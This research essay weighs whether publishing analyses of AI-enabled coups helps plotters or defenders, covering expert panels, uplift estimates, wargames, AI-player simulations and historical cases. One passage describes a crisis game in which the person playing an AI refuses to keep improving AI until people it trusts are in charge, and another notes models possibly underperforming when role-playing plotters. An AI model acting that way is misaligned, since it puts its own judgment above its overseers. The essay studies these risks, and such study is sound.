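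Gryphon had good reason to avoid false precision, and its checklist shows why a study passed or failed. But the rule about earlier publication is too generous. Most of Active Site's novices failed the core tasks even though they could look up published methods, and a clearer text could have helped them even if it contained nothing new. Casagrande's team partly accounted for this by noting where published methods required specialist skill.

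The rule would be even more misleading for governance analysis. Luttwak's handbook on coups is already in print, so a new work that collected old ideas and applied them to AI might pass the checklist as harmless. The checklist would miss Bostrom's attention hazard entirely, because that hazard concerns information that is already public.

### A worked estimate

Putting numbers on a publication's effect would at least show where experts disagree. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that there is a 0.3 chance that a text, or its main argument, reaches an actor who is going to attempt a power grab. If it does, there is a 0.1 chance that it contains something useful that the actor would not otherwise have known in time. And if it does contain something useful, it raises the actor's chance of success by a quarter. The expected rise in risk is:

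0.3 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0075, or 0.75 per cent

This rise is relative, so a yearly risk of 0.0004 would become 0.000403, which adds one successful power grab about every 330,000 years. No one could detect a change of that size from any historical record.

If experts' errors are typically threefold, there is about a 68 per cent chance that the true value of each factor lies between a third and three times the estimate. The Active Site forecasts suggest that this assumption is not too pessimistic. Even the superforecasters' median forecast for the group with models was three times too high, and the virologists' was nearly eight times too high.

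Errors in a product multiply, but independent errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the combined error is √3 × ln 3 = 1.90, or a factor of 6.7. The 68 per cent range for the rise in risk therefore runs from about 0.1 to 5 per cent.

If the text also has a 5 per cent chance of prompting safeguards that cut the risk by a fifth, the expected reduction is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 per cent, which would offset a rise of about 1 per cent. This break-even point is well inside the 68 per cent range for the attackers' gain, and only slightly above the central estimate of 0.75 per cent. To narrow the range enough to exclude it, experts would have to estimate each of the three factors to within about 20 per cent, and no panel described here has come close to that precision.

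Publication looks slightly beneficial on the central estimate, but someone who wants to minimise the chance of a power grab should use the average of the possible values. A few very large values pull the attackers' average gain up to about 3 per cent, even if reach and novelty cannot exceed 1. Publication then looks harmful if the defenders' gain is treated as known. But if experts make threefold errors about the chance of prompting safeguards and about the safeguards' effect, the average benefit also rises to nearly 3 per cent, and the harm and benefit almost cancel. The answer depends mainly on how likely experts think extreme outcomes are, which they have the least experience of judging.

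The estimate also leaves out attempts that the text itself prompts, because it covers only the a×Δs term of the net-effect formula, which is the help to people who would have tried anyway. If the text also made attempts 1 per cent more frequent, the central estimate would rise to about 1.75 per cent and pass the break-even point. An expert on military planning may not know whether a report would inspire a reader to make an attempt, so estimating this effect probably requires a different panel.

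Even so, splitting the question helps researchers see what to measure. They could survey officials about whether they had heard of a report, and ask retired officials how much of it was new to them. If these two surveys measured reach and novelty exactly, experts would only need to estimate the gain in success, and the range would narrow to between 0.25 and 2.25 per cent. That would be a large improvement, though the range would still include the break-even point.

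### What could go wrong with a panel

Experts improve when they learn how their earlier estimates turned out, but nobody has learned how much a governance analysis helped a plotter. Cooke's method uses calibration questions to try to make up for this missing feedback. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) prefers questions about future events to questions about the past, and distinguishes questions in the experts' own field from questions in adjacent fields. For calibration, a panel could predict how many legislators' offices will open a report, whether a developer will adopt a particular audit within a year, or how many coup attempts will occur in the next year.

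The first two questions would be good tests of judgment about reach and defence, but none of the three would test whether someone can tell how much a text improves a plotter's odds. Colson and Cooke warn that a study loses credibility if readers do not accept that performance on the calibration questions indicates performance on the target questions. They also cite the view that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour, as the outcome of a coup does.

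The pool of people who have thought carefully about AI-enabled coups is also small, and many of them know one another's work. The worked estimate depends on errors in the three factors being independent, but experts who share the view that AI is very powerful and that would-be usurpers read publications closely might overestimate all three. If the errors were perfectly correlated, they would not cancel, and the range would widen from 0.1–5 per cent to about 0.03–20 per cent. The panel would probably not notice, because its members would take their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

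Adding people with different backgrounds, such as historians of coups, former officers, civil servants and superforecasters, would help. The forecasts of the Active Site trial give some reason to think that outsiders with a record of good judgment can match or beat specialists. But someone would still have to brief them on the subject, and the dispute over the NSABB's meeting shows how much suspicion the choice of briefings can cause.

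At present, authors usually judge for themselves whether their work is safe to publish. Hadshar's approach of asking how much the relevant actor already knows is sensible, and an author may understand the text better than any reviewer. However, authors want their work to matter, so they have a motive to believe that defenders will act on it and that attackers would have thought of it anyway. Both beliefs favour publication. An especially cautious author might instead withhold something useful.

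The NSABB separated explaining the research from judging it by hearing from Fouchier and Kawaoka but leaving the vote to its members. Gryphon similarly interviewed researchers about their methods and the purpose of their experiments, then drew its own conclusions. A publisher of governance analysis could do the same with little effort by having authors explain their text and answer questions while people with no stake in it estimate the uplift.

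But each additional reviewer is another person who has read the draft, and a good discussion is likely to improve the ideas as well as the estimates. Experts have to think like an attacker to estimate how much a passage would help one. Confidentiality offers limited protection, as Osterholm's leaked letter illustrates. The danger is modest if the author intends to publish anyway, because reviewers only see the text a few months early. It is more serious if the panel decides against publication, because the review has already spread the most hazardous ideas among capable people. Splitting the question helps here too. Experts who estimate a report's reach need only know its subject and publisher, so the organisers can show the text only to the few who judge novelty and gain.

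### Ranking two drafts

The strongest reply to these doubts is that authors seldom need an absolute number. Davidson and Hadshar both favour publishing something, and the choice is often between a more abstract draft and a more detailed one. An expert who cannot say whether either draft raises the risk by 0.1 or 5 per cent may still know which would help an attacker more.

An expert's comparison of two drafts can be more reliable than their estimate of the uplift from either one. The drafts have the same likely readers and concern the same institutions, so much of the expert's error will be common to both and will cancel in the comparison. Suppose one draft would help attackers twice as much as the other. If the expert's errors on the two drafts were independent, with a typical size of 6.7-fold as in the worked estimate, the expert would rank them correctly only about 60 per cent of the time.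 If the independent error on each draft were only 1.5-fold and the rest were shared, the figure would be about 89 per cent.

The H5N1 votes fit this pattern. Members disagreed about whether Fouchier's paper was dangerous, but the majority attached conditions only to that paper, and the minority considered Kawaoka's less enabling. Both sides apparently ranked the papers in the same order but disagreed about the level of risk. Agreement does not prove that the order was right. In the Active Site survey, the median forecasts of the whole sample, the superforecasters and the virologists were all that novices with models would do better than novices without them, but the trial could not confirm that order.

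An author also needs more than a ranking of drafts by their danger to defenders' interests. The more detailed draft may help defenders more too, so the panel would have to rank the drafts by benefit as well and then weigh the benefit against the danger. If the detailed draft came first in both rankings, the panel would again have to estimate how large the danger and the benefit are. A ranking also cannot show whether the better of two drafts is good enough to publish.

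Researchers could test the claim in fields where they can observe what happened after publication. They could show security specialists pairs of old reports on software flaws, with identifying details removed, ask which report in each pair led to faster attacks, and check the answers against attack records. If specialists choose correctly 70 per cent of the time, about 47 pairs would give an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing their skill from guessing. Biologists could likewise predict which descriptions of a tool would most help a coding agent to rebuild it, before anyone runs the agent.

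Success in software or biology might not carry over to writing about institutions, so the same study should include some governance drafts. Two panels that never meet could rank the same pairs without knowing who wrote them. If the panels agreed only about as often as chance would predict, neither would be worth consulting. If they agreed more often, researchers could compare their novelty rankings with what former officials say they learned from each draft. That would check one of the three factors directly and leave the gain in an attacker's chance of success as the main thing experts still had to judge unaided.

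## Red-team exercises and simulations

Experts who estimate what a plotter would gain from a text have to imagine the plotter. In a red-team exercise, people play the adversary, and researchers can record which weaknesses the players notice, which options they choose, and how other players respond. But researchers can't observe whether a plan would work. For example, a player can announce that the army has joined the plot without persuading any real soldiers, so an umpire, a panel of judges or a roll of the dice has to decide what happens next.

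### Weapon plans on paper

In May 1964, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to assess how easily nuclear weapons might spread. It paid three physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources, with basic computing and technical support. The experiment ended in April 1967, after three person-years of work. According to a heavily redacted summary, the laboratory's experts apparently judged the design credible.

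Nobody built the weapon, so the finding covers only its design, not the materials and industry that a country would need. But the judges could compare the design with well-tested physics and with weapons that worked, while people judging a plan to seize a state have nothing comparable. The experiment also had no comparison group, so it could not show how much any one publication had helped. It did show what three able people could do with the public literature, which is the baseline for measuring uplift.

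RAND added a comparison group in 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 15 teams that played malicious groups planning an attack in one of four scenarios. Each member had up to 80 hours over seven weeks. All the teams could use the internet, and 11 also had one of two language models. Experts in biology and security scored the written plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale, discussed their disagreements and rescored most of the plans.

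The main comparison covered 12 of the teams. The eight with a model averaged 3.30 points and the four without averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64 per cent of the time. The scores imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. With so few teams, the true effect would have had to be about 1.4 points for RAND to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) quotes RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack", but 12 plans are too few to establish that.

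The models dated from the summer of 2023, and one of them refused many detailed questions, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. The differences between teams are still instructive. Of three teams that worked on the same scenario with the same model, one with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models scored 1.25, one with a more suitable mix of skills scored 3.24, and one made up of language-model specialists scored 5.24. The gap between the highest and lowest of these scores was about 18 times the average gap between teams with a model and teams without one.

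The top score is somewhat inflated, because only four experts marked that plan and it skipped the discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The specialists' skill with models does not seem to explain the score either. Mouton and colleagues concluded from chat logs and interviews that the team had done well on the biology mainly by reading the academic literature carefully. Published texts may therefore have helped this team more than the model did. But the team chose its own reading, and nobody knows how it would have done without those texts.

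### Contested and abused power in the United States

Two American projects have used exercises to study something much closer to a power grab. Rosa Brooks, a former Defense Department official, and the historian Nils Gilman launched the Transition Integrity Project in late 2019 because they were concerned that the Trump administration might disrupt the next presidential election. In June 2020, 67 people, including former governors, campaign staff, journalists and election-law experts, took part in one or more of four exercises. The project's *Preventing a Disrupted Presidential Election and Transition* (2020) describes the design and results.

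Each exercise had seven teams of two or three people, representing the two campaigns, each party's elected officials, federal employees, the media and the public. One exercise began with an unclear result, one with a comfortable win for Joe Biden, one with a narrow Biden win, and one with Donald Trump winning the Electoral College but losing the popular vote. Teams could attempt any move, and its success depended on arguments among the teams, the umpires' judgment and dice.

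In all four exercises, the team playing Trump immediately cast doubt on the official result. The report concluded that an incumbent who ignores norms has a huge advantage, and that power rather than the courts might settle a close election. It also gave reasons to treat the results with caution. The military refused to support Trump's team, but the players had just seen real commanders behave cautiously, which may have influenced them. Players often persuaded state legislatures or governors to defy the popular vote, though few participants knew how those institutions would behave. The two campaigns may have failed to compromise because the game rewarded partisan moves.

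The 2020 election and its aftermath were a rough test of the exercises. Trump did contest the result, and his supporters stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021, a date the project had identified as a likely point of conflict. No state legislature sent Congress electors who defied the popular vote, so the players had probably made that step look too easy. One election can't show how well such exercises predict in general, but it suggests that these players anticipated a candidate's intentions better than they anticipated how institutions would respond.

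Brooks and Gilman ran a second set of exercises, the Democracy Futures Project, in May and June 2024 with the journalist Barton Gellman of the Brennan Center for Justice, a think tank in New York. Gellman described the exercises in *How to Harden Our Defenses Against an Authoritarian President* (Brennan Center, 2024). The 175 participants included former cabinet secretaries, members of Congress and retired generals, and many played roles they had once held. Each of the five games began with Trump winning a second term. Republicans or former Republicans played the president, and the organisers asked them to rely on his public promises.

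The presidents in these games had a structural advantage over their lawful opponents, and in two of the five they overwhelmed the opposition by acting on many fronts at once. Lawsuits were usually too slow to stop them. Some of the resistance was unexpected. A governor allied with the president objected to losing his National Guard soldiers, and generals slowed down an order by asking exactly what it meant, though they never disobeyed one. Even though the players had done similar jobs, they ran into questions about their legal authority that they had never considered. An exercise can uncover such questions without predicting anything, so that officials can look for answers before they need them.

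### Claims that the exercise was the plot

The 2020 report was meant to alert the public, but some readers took it as evidence of a conspiracy. In *From Death Threats to Lies*, published in The American Mind, Michael Anton, a former spokesman for Trump's National Security Council, called it "a plot hidden in plain sight." By his account, an earlier article of his making the same case spread rapidly on the right. He wrote that the report promised a "street fight" if Biden lost, but in the report the phrase warns planners that a contested election might not be settled in court.

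Anton's suspicion had some basis. In the exercise in which Trump won the Electoral College but lost the popular vote, Biden's team tried to overturn certified results in some states. The news site Public later said that the players had "plotted" to challenge a Trump victory, and cited the project while defending Trump's efforts to contest the 2020 election. The report therefore gave one side material to justify conduct that the project's organisers had wanted to prevent. Other readers found the exercises silly. Alex Burns of Politico, quoted by Election Law Blog, recalled Democratic planning exercises of that period as "high-concept role play for political elites".

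In 2024, conservatives held an exercise under the same name, with the incumbent Biden as the suspected threat. The Federalist's *In 2020 the Left Predicted Trump Would Cling to Office* (2024), an organiser's account, says the exercise involved 50 experts and ran for ten days. Its report was *Anticipating Election Disruptions to Ensure a Safe Transition of Presidential Power* (Ellwanger, Howell and DeVore, 2024). *Analysis Examines What Happens If Biden Clings to Power* (Lucas, 2024) reports that the document described Biden as "very well-positioned to hold the White House by force". Biden left the race ten days after the report came out and handed over power the following January.

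Both projects concluded that an incumbent president has dangerous advantages, and their organisers had opposite politics, so the agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. But each project also identified the other side's president as the threat. Someone who read only one of the reports might believe that the other party was preparing to seize power, and that belief could start the scramble that Hadshar fears. The 2020 report similarly warned that breaches of norms by Trump might push Democrats to respond in kind, out of perceived self-defence.

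The Democracy Futures exercises met a milder version of the same suspicion. Naked Capitalism's *Democrat War Games* (2024) discussed them alongside a proposal for mass protest and asked whether Democrats might attempt a "color revolution", a term for popular uprisings that topple governments. These reactions show that readers may use a report for purposes its authors never intended, even when the exercise is called nonpartisan, but they don't show that an exercise ever helped a plotter.

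### Exercises about advanced AI

Most exercises about advanced AI simulate races between countries or companies, or AI systems that escape control. In Intelligence Rising, a game that academics have been developing since 2019, players take the roles of government leaders and company executives. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the games supported fears that runaway competition would lead to reckless adoption of unsafe technology.

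RAND has run "hundreds" of simulated crises over very advanced AI, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of one of these simulations, in which players advise the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The most senior officials are the defenders in this exercise, whereas a study of power grabs would have to treat some of them as possible attackers.

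*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* is a participant's account of the AI Futures Project's game, in which about a dozen people play parts such as the US president, the AI safety community and the AI. In one run, the US administration took over an AI company, and the person playing the AI refused to keep improving AI until people the AI trusted were in charge. Whether AI would obey a usurper is one of the central questions about AI-enabled coups, but the game could only show how one human player chose to answer it.

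The starting assumptions can decide who wins a simulation game. In one version, the United States had an unusually competent and cautious government, and the humans won easily by pausing AI development. The AI systems won easily when China had the competent and cautious government instead.

None of these games compares players who were given an analysis of power grabs with players who weren't. The organisers already have the players, rules and umpires to do this, but the text's effect would be hard to separate from everything else that happens in a full game. A smaller exercise without moves or dice would be easier to interpret.

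### A feasible experiment

In the nearest feasible experiment, former officials would assess an invented state. Researchers would describe its constitution, armed forces, civil service and use of AI, and build in, say, 20 weaknesses of varying subtlety. A random half of the participants would read the analysis being tested, and the others would read an extract of similar length from an older book on coups, so that the comparison mainly measures what the analysis adds. All participants would then write down where the state is most vulnerable and why. Judges who did not know which text each person had read would count the weaknesses that person found.

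Participants would assess the state rather than plan its overthrow, which limits the danger of what they write and their legal risk. The built-in weaknesses would give the judges an answer key, but the judges would also need a rule for crediting real weaknesses that the researchers had not intended. If the analysis covered only ten of the 20 weaknesses, a gain on those ten alone would suggest that readers had learned its content, while a gain on all 20 would suggest that it had made them search more carefully.

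Suppose the control group finds eight weaknesses on average, with a standard deviation of three, and readers find 9.5. Detecting this difference with 80 per cent power would take about 63 people in each group. If participants also assessed a different invented state before reading anything, and their scores on the two states had a correlation of 0.7, about 32 people in each group would be enough. The Democracy Futures Project recruited 175 participants, so either design is realistic.

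Testing teams would better reflect how people plan in real life. But if team scores varied as much as individual scores, 63 teams of three in each of the two groups would require 378 people. It would be cheaper to test individuals first and test teams only if the text had a clear effect.

Blinding the judges would need some care, because someone who has just read Forethought's report may write about "secret loyalties", which would reveal that person's group. An assistant could paraphrase the answers before they are judged, or participants could enter them in a standard form. In their study of 527 novices, Gupta and colleagues had at least two technical and two operational experts score each attack plan, and called in another expert when the scores differed too much. The same rule would suit this experiment, where experts may disagree about whether two people have described the same weakness.

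The exercise would directly measure whether the text changes what people notice, which would replace much of the guesswork about novelty in the earlier worked estimate. It would provide almost no evidence about whether a real attempt would succeed, because noticing that a state depends too heavily on one supplier of military AI is very different from controlling that supplier. Like the biology trials, it would also not measure any effect on motive.

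### Defenders in the same experiment

A list of a state's weaknesses is as useful to a defender as to an attacker. If participants who read a publication found more weaknesses than those who didn't, both supporters and opponents of publication could cite the result as evidence. To measure the benefit to defenders separately, researchers would also need participants to play defenders with a limited budget for safeguards, and would give the text to a random half of them.

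The researchers could then compare every attacker's list with every defender's safeguards and count the weaknesses the attacker found that the defender had not covered. The figures in this example are invented.

| Who reads the analysis | Weaknesses attackers find | Share defenders leave uncovered | Found and uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 | 60% | 4.8 |
| Attackers only | 10 | 60% | 6.0 |
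| Defenders only | 8 | 40% | 3.2 |
| Both | 10 | 40% | 4.0 |

The number of exposed weaknesses rises from 4.8 to 6 if only attackers read the analysis, but falls to 4 if defenders read it too, as they can after publication. A trial with only attackers would have shown the increase and missed the reduction.

This design overstates how well defenders would do, because a safeguard in an invented state takes effect as soon as someone writes it down, whereas a real one may need legislation that a would-be usurper can block. Counting weaknesses is also a crude measure. An attacker may need only one, in which case reducing the number from 4.8 to 4 might hardly lower the chance of success. Judges could weight the weaknesses by severity, but the weights would again be expert opinion.

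A tabletop exercise could add time pressure and changing information. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes one for people who defend against online influence campaigns. Participants would receive evidence in stages and decide each time what is happening, how confident they are and what would change their minds. The exercise would compare three methods of analysis. A version for power grabs could give half of the defenders a governance analysis and record how early each group raises the alarm. It should also include cases in which nothing is wrong, because readers who have just learned about coups may suspect one where there is none, and false accusations against lawful officials would be a harm caused by publication.

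### How much depends on the players

Full role-play exercises usually have very few runs. The president overwhelmed the opposition in two of the five Democracy Futures games. Even if those had been five repeats of one game, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 5 to 85 per cent. Trump's team cast doubt on the election result in all four games in 2020, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 40 per cent. Both calculations treat the runs as independent, although the same people designed all of them and some people may have played more than once.

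Chance and umpires' decisions also make results vary. In one Democracy Futures game, the controller rolled a pair of 20-sided dice to decide whether soldiers and protesters would clash violently. The rolls largely averted bloodshed, and Gellman acknowledged that the game could have ended differently with another roll. Organisers could measure this variation with little effort by replaying the game from the same position several times with new rolls or a different umpire.

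People who watched the same games can also draw opposite lessons from them. In The New Republic's *I Helped Run “War Games” on Trump’s Plans. They Were Not Reassuring*, Brooks wrote that large protests "consistently backfired", because the president's players portrayed them as riots and used them to justify crackdowns. Gellman, her co-organiser, concluded that democracy might depend on persistent, large-scale protest. Both may be right, since a tactic can be risky and still be the last one available. But a defender deciding whether to organise a march would get conflicting advice from two of the games' organisers. The assessment experiment largely avoids this problem if the researchers decide what to count before anyone takes part.

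Players don't share the motives of the people they represent, and may not sympathise with them. In Galen's *America's Dark Future*, a participant says the organisers asked him to play one of the "ideological freaks" on the president's side. Someone who sees a role that way may play it as more ruthless or less intelligent than the real person. Participants' political preferences also affect what they conclude from a game. In The New Republic's *Here's How President Trump Would Run Roughshod Over Our Democracy*, a player wrote that the game's core conclusion was the need to get out the vote for Kamala Harris.

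Gupta and colleagues gave participants a one-page profile of the attacker's life and motives to help them think like the attacker. A profile can't make participants fear prison as a real plotter would, so exercises are probably better at finding options than at predicting which one a plotter would choose. The assessment experiment depends less on motive because it measures what people notice, not what they would do. Even so, a retired general with no wish to seize power may think less hard about the problem than someone who has wanted power for years.

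Organisers also have to decide how much to publish. A technical exercise can report scores and keep the plans private, as RAND did. The Transition Integrity Project wanted citizens and officials to prepare for particular events, so it had to describe them. The assessment experiment would resemble RAND's study, because readers would need to know how many weaknesses each group found, but only the research team would need the list.

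### Language models as players

Simulated players could help make up for the shortage of exercise runs. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, notes that red-teaming with human experts is expensive, hard to scale and vulnerable to individual analysts' biases. It describes a wargame about the defence of the Arctic in which AI played the adversary. The organisers wanted to know whether the AI could pursue coherent aims over several turns, keep within limits on escalation and behave in ways that experts would recognise as realistic. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre held its first wargame experiment with AI in November 2025 to find out whether people and AI could work together in such games, according to its *From Strategy to Code* (2025).

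Simulated players can look realistic to experts without behaving as people do. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) tested their behavior by comparing language models with national security experts in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed significantly in the individual actions they chose. When the models simulated a discussion among players, the players agreed with one another far too readily. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its decisions. Newer models may play a character better, but an exercise about plotters would be of little use if a ruthless general and a timid one made the same choices.

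Running more simulations cannot correct a bias that the simulated players share. If a text helps people find one more weakness but helps a model find two, a thousand runs will precisely estimate the effect on the model and still overstate the effect on people. Models may also refuse to play a plotter, or perform below their ability in the role. Like the coding agents that rebuilt biological tools, a model may have seen a published analysis in training, so researchers would have to test unpublished drafts.

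Before relying on the models, researchers could give the same pairs of drafts to models and to human participants, and check whether both gained more from the same draft in each pair. If they usually did, models could screen many drafts cheaply, and former officials would need to test only the doubtful ones.

A model can also serve as the tool a plotter would use, a role that does not require it to behave like a person. Researchers would ask it to assess the invented state with and without an unpublished draft. If it found the same weaknesses both times, the draft would probably add little to what a reader with access to that model could learn by asking it, though the draft might still prompt someone to ask.

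## Historical analogues

The readers in an exercise are playing a part, but a few past publications reached people who actually held or wanted power, and some of those readers left records of what they read. These publications can serve as historical analogues, which are past cases that people use to judge a similar present one.

An analogue is most useful when records show whether the actor had the text, whether it changed what the actor did, whether the actor would have managed without it, and what defenders did with it. Possession is usually the easiest of these to establish, but on its own it is weak evidence of influence.

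### Testing a story by its traces

Historians and political scientists often answer such questions by process tracing. They work out what traces a causal story would have left if it were true, then look for them in letters, drafts, diaries and testimony. A trace is stronger evidence the less likely it would be if the story were false.

If a report shaped a plot, the plotters or their advisers must have known its contents before they settled their plans. If they had finished planning before the report appeared, that would refute the claim that it influenced them. Political scientists call this a hoop test. Passing it adds little support, since many people read things and do nothing about them. A smoking gun is evidence that would be very surprising unless the claim were true. A private note in which a plotter credits the report with changing the plan would come close. The lack of such a note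 proves little, because few plotters would write one.

A plot's resemblance to a text is weak evidence of copying, since a plotter can think of a good idea without reading it. The evidence is stronger if the plot repeats an unusual mistake found only in that text.

### Luttwak's handbook and General Oufkir

The military strategist Edward Luttwak published *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* in 1968. It explains how to overthrow a government, so if any publication has helped plotters, this one should have. In the preface to the revised edition, Luttwak (2016) says that an annotated copy was found in the study of General Mohamed Oufkir, Morocco's defence minister, after Oufkir's failed plot against King Hassan II in 1972.

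No independent confirmation of the story has been found. An account from ADST, an American association that records diplomats' memories, describes an earlier attempt on the king in July 1971 but does not mention the book. It also places Oufkir's own plot one month after that attempt, instead of 13. Two better sources are Smith (1999), *Oufkir, un destin marocain*, a biography for which Oufkir's widow and children told their story, and Pédron (1972), *Échec au roi*, which covered the plots in the year of Oufkir's death. If a relative, a police inventory or a press report from the time mentioned the annotated copy, the story would no longer depend on the book's author. Retellings have exaggerated the story, and some place bloodied copies on dead plotters' desks after several coups.

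Even if Luttwak is right, the copy shows only that Oufkir read the book. He had good reason to study a handbook on coups, since he was a minister responsible for preventing them and had led the forces that put down the 1971 coup attempt against the king. A reviewer quoted by the publisher found in the book "as much wisdom on the counter-coup as on the coup itself". Oufkir's margin notes might show whether he was reading to plan a coup or to prevent one, but nobody seems to have published them.

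He could probably have mounted his attempt without the book, because he knew the Moroccan forces from his career and had just watched another attempt collapse. The book might have encouraged him to try, but his attempt failed too.

Bayes' rule shows how little an annotated copy should change anyone's mind:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the trace if the book mattered / chance of the trace if it did not)

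Suppose, using invented numbers, that the handbook mattered to 10 per cent of the plotters who owned it, meaning that it changed what they did. Of those plotters, 90 per cent annotated their copy. Of the rest, who owned it for their work or out of curiosity, 50 per cent did. An annotated copy is therefore 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times as likely if the book mattered. Finding one raises the odds that the book mattered from 1/9, or 0.11, to 0.2, and the probability from 10 per cent to 0.2 / 1.2, or 17 per cent.

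That calculation assumes the copy's existence. If there were a 30 per cent chance that the story would have circulated without an annotated copy, the ratio would fall to 1.43, the probability would fall to 14 per cent, and other traces would count for more.

| What turns up | How many times as likely if the book mattered | Probability that it mattered, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A copy with no annotations | 0.2 | 2% |
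| A story about an annotated copy | 1.43 | 14% |
| An annotated copy | 1.8 | 17% |
| Notes that match an unusual decision in the plot | 10 | 53% |
| A private letter in which the plotter credits the book | 50 | 85% |

The starting estimate matters as much as the evidence. Someone who began at 50 per cent would reach 64 per cent after seeing the annotated copy, and might call the case probable. A sceptic who began lower would reach only 17 per cent on the same evidence.

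There is even less evidence about defenders. Harvard University Press's web page for Luttwak's book says it "inspired anti-coup precautions around the world", but gives no example. Many governments did take precautions after 1968, but they also had dozens of real coups to learn from. A training syllabus that assigned the book, or a minister's memo that cited it, would support the publisher's claim. The book's academic use is the easiest to document, since Powell and Thyne drew on Luttwak's list of coups for their dataset.

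### The Electoral Count Act

Scholarship on how the United States counts presidential votes is much better documented. Each state appoints electors, who vote in December. Congress meets on 6 January to count their votes, with the vice president presiding. The Electoral Count Act of 1887 set the rules for disputes, and scholars had pointed out its weaknesses for years before the 2020 election.

In *Is the Electoral Count Act Unconstitutional?* (2002), Vasan Kesavan argued that the central part of the Act was invalid, partly because one Congress cannot bind later ones. *Preparing for a Disputed Presidential Election* (Foley, 2019) described a crisis that might follow if late-counted ballots erased a candidate's early lead and Congress then received conflicting votes from the same state. In its most frightening scenario, the dispute was still unresolved on inauguration day and the military was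 unsure who was commander-in-chief. Foley, a law professor at Ohio State University, wrote the paper as a warning and urged Congress to amend the Act.

After Donald Trump lost the 2020 election, two lawyers, Kenneth Chesebro and John Eastman, wrote memos on how he might still win the electoral vote count. In the disciplinary case *In the Matter of John Charles Eastman*, the State Bar Court of California found that Eastman had conspired with Trump and others to obstruct the count. Eastman disputed every finding against him. According to the State Bar of California, the California Supreme Court disbarred him in April 2026.

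The published memos cite little of the scholarship. Chesebro (2020), *The Real Deadline for Settling a State's Electoral Votes*, lists Kesavan's article in a footnote, among other works, to support the view that the Act might not bind Congress. Its main argument is about timing and relies on a history of Hawaii's electoral votes after the 1960 election, which Chesebro adapted from a blog post. His bolder memo less than three weeks later, *Important That All Trump-Pence Electors Vote on December 14*, raises the possibility that Vice President Mike Pence could claim sole power to count the votes, and cites neither Kesavan nor Foley. Eastman's memo of 3 January 2021, *January 6 scenario*, claims "very solid legal authority" for that power but names no law review article. Its only link is to a column arguing that Republicans could not win by sending the election to the House of Representatives.

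Emails that Congress later published show that Foley's article played a part, which the memos alone would not suggest. Bruce Colbert, who ran a property owners' association in California, was drafting a letter to Trump with Eastman and had been urging Eastman to read the article since October. Colbert wrote in *New Recommendations for Letter to President Trump* (2020) that the letter dealt with legal problems Foley had raised and with the outcomes of two of the Transition Integrity Project's games. On 3 December, Eastman replied, "Finished the Foley article; interesting."

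So Eastman had read the text a month before his longer memo, but it is much less clear that it changed what he did. On 16 October, he had rejected Colbert's claim that the vice president decides which votes count. In the email of 3 December, he was already discussing how to defend that claim in court. But he had told Colbert on 9 November that he was part of Trump's legal team, so having a new client could explain the change just as well as having read the text.

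At his trial, Eastman said he had relied on several publications, including Kesavan's article, Foley's, and an earlier one that Foley co-wrote. He had kept no notes of his research. He attributed his change of mind to his exchange with Colbert and to an online article by two other law professors. The trial judge did not believe him and found that the change coincided more closely with his representation of Trump. The State Bar Court of California upheld that finding.

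Both lawyers could probably have built their arguments without either article. The dispute is over a single sentence of the Constitution, which says in the passive voice that the votes "shall then be counted", and Eastman had pointed this out himself in October. Colbert, who was not a constitutional scholar, relied far more visibly on Foley. Shevlane and Dafoe would expect that, since moderately capable readers gain most from publication. However, Colbert's draft did not become the plan. Eastman refused to sign it in October and was still putting off work on it in December.

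Eastman also used scholarship to make an argument he already had look respectable, a use that estimates of uplift can easily miss. On 5 January, the day before the count, he emailed Kesavan's article to Pence's lawyer, whose cooperation he needed, and wrote that there were "very credible arguments on both sides" (Eastman, 2021). Pence refused to go along. The article was an odd choice, because Kesavan described counting as a seemingly mechanical task and concluded that even votes cast against the electors' pledges must count, which hardly helps a vice president who wants to reject votes.

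Chesebro used the work of Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor, in much the same way. Tribe had written a sentence about what Florida's legislature had decided in 2000, and Chesebro presented the end of it as a general rule, according to Just Security. He also cited Tribe for the view that the Act could not tie the Senate's hands. Tribe replied that he had never embraced the proposition (Above the Law, 2023). Authors who limit the detail they print can still be cited for things they did not say.

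Some of the resemblance between Foley's article and later events is not evidence of influence. The NZ Herald quoted a scene Foley imagined, in which Trump's lead in Pennsylvania shrinks day by day and Trump tweets about the election being stolen. Foley had inferred from earlier elections that late-counted votes in Pennsylvania would favour Democrats. If he was right about that and about Trump's temperament, events would resemble his article whether or not anyone near Trump had read it.

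Congress amended the Act in December 2022 to make clear that the vice president has no power to settle disputes over electoral votes and to make it harder for members to object to electoral votes. Foley's article had been public for more than three years by then, so the warning alone had not been enough. In a press release on its staff report, the Committee on House Administration (2022) gave the events leading up to the attack on the Capitol as the reason for reform.

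Scholars helped design the reform of the Electoral Count Act. Bauer (2022), in *Testimony before the Senate Rules Committee on Electoral Count Act Reform*, described a bipartisan group of lawyers that had worked out principles for it. An expert writing on Election Law Blog said the House committee's report endorsed many positions he and his colleagues had taken. A Cato Institute briefing paper on Congress's role in the count cites Kesavan. None of this evidence links a specific clause of the new law to Kesavan or Foley, but years of scholarship probably made a good bill easier to write once Congress wanted one.

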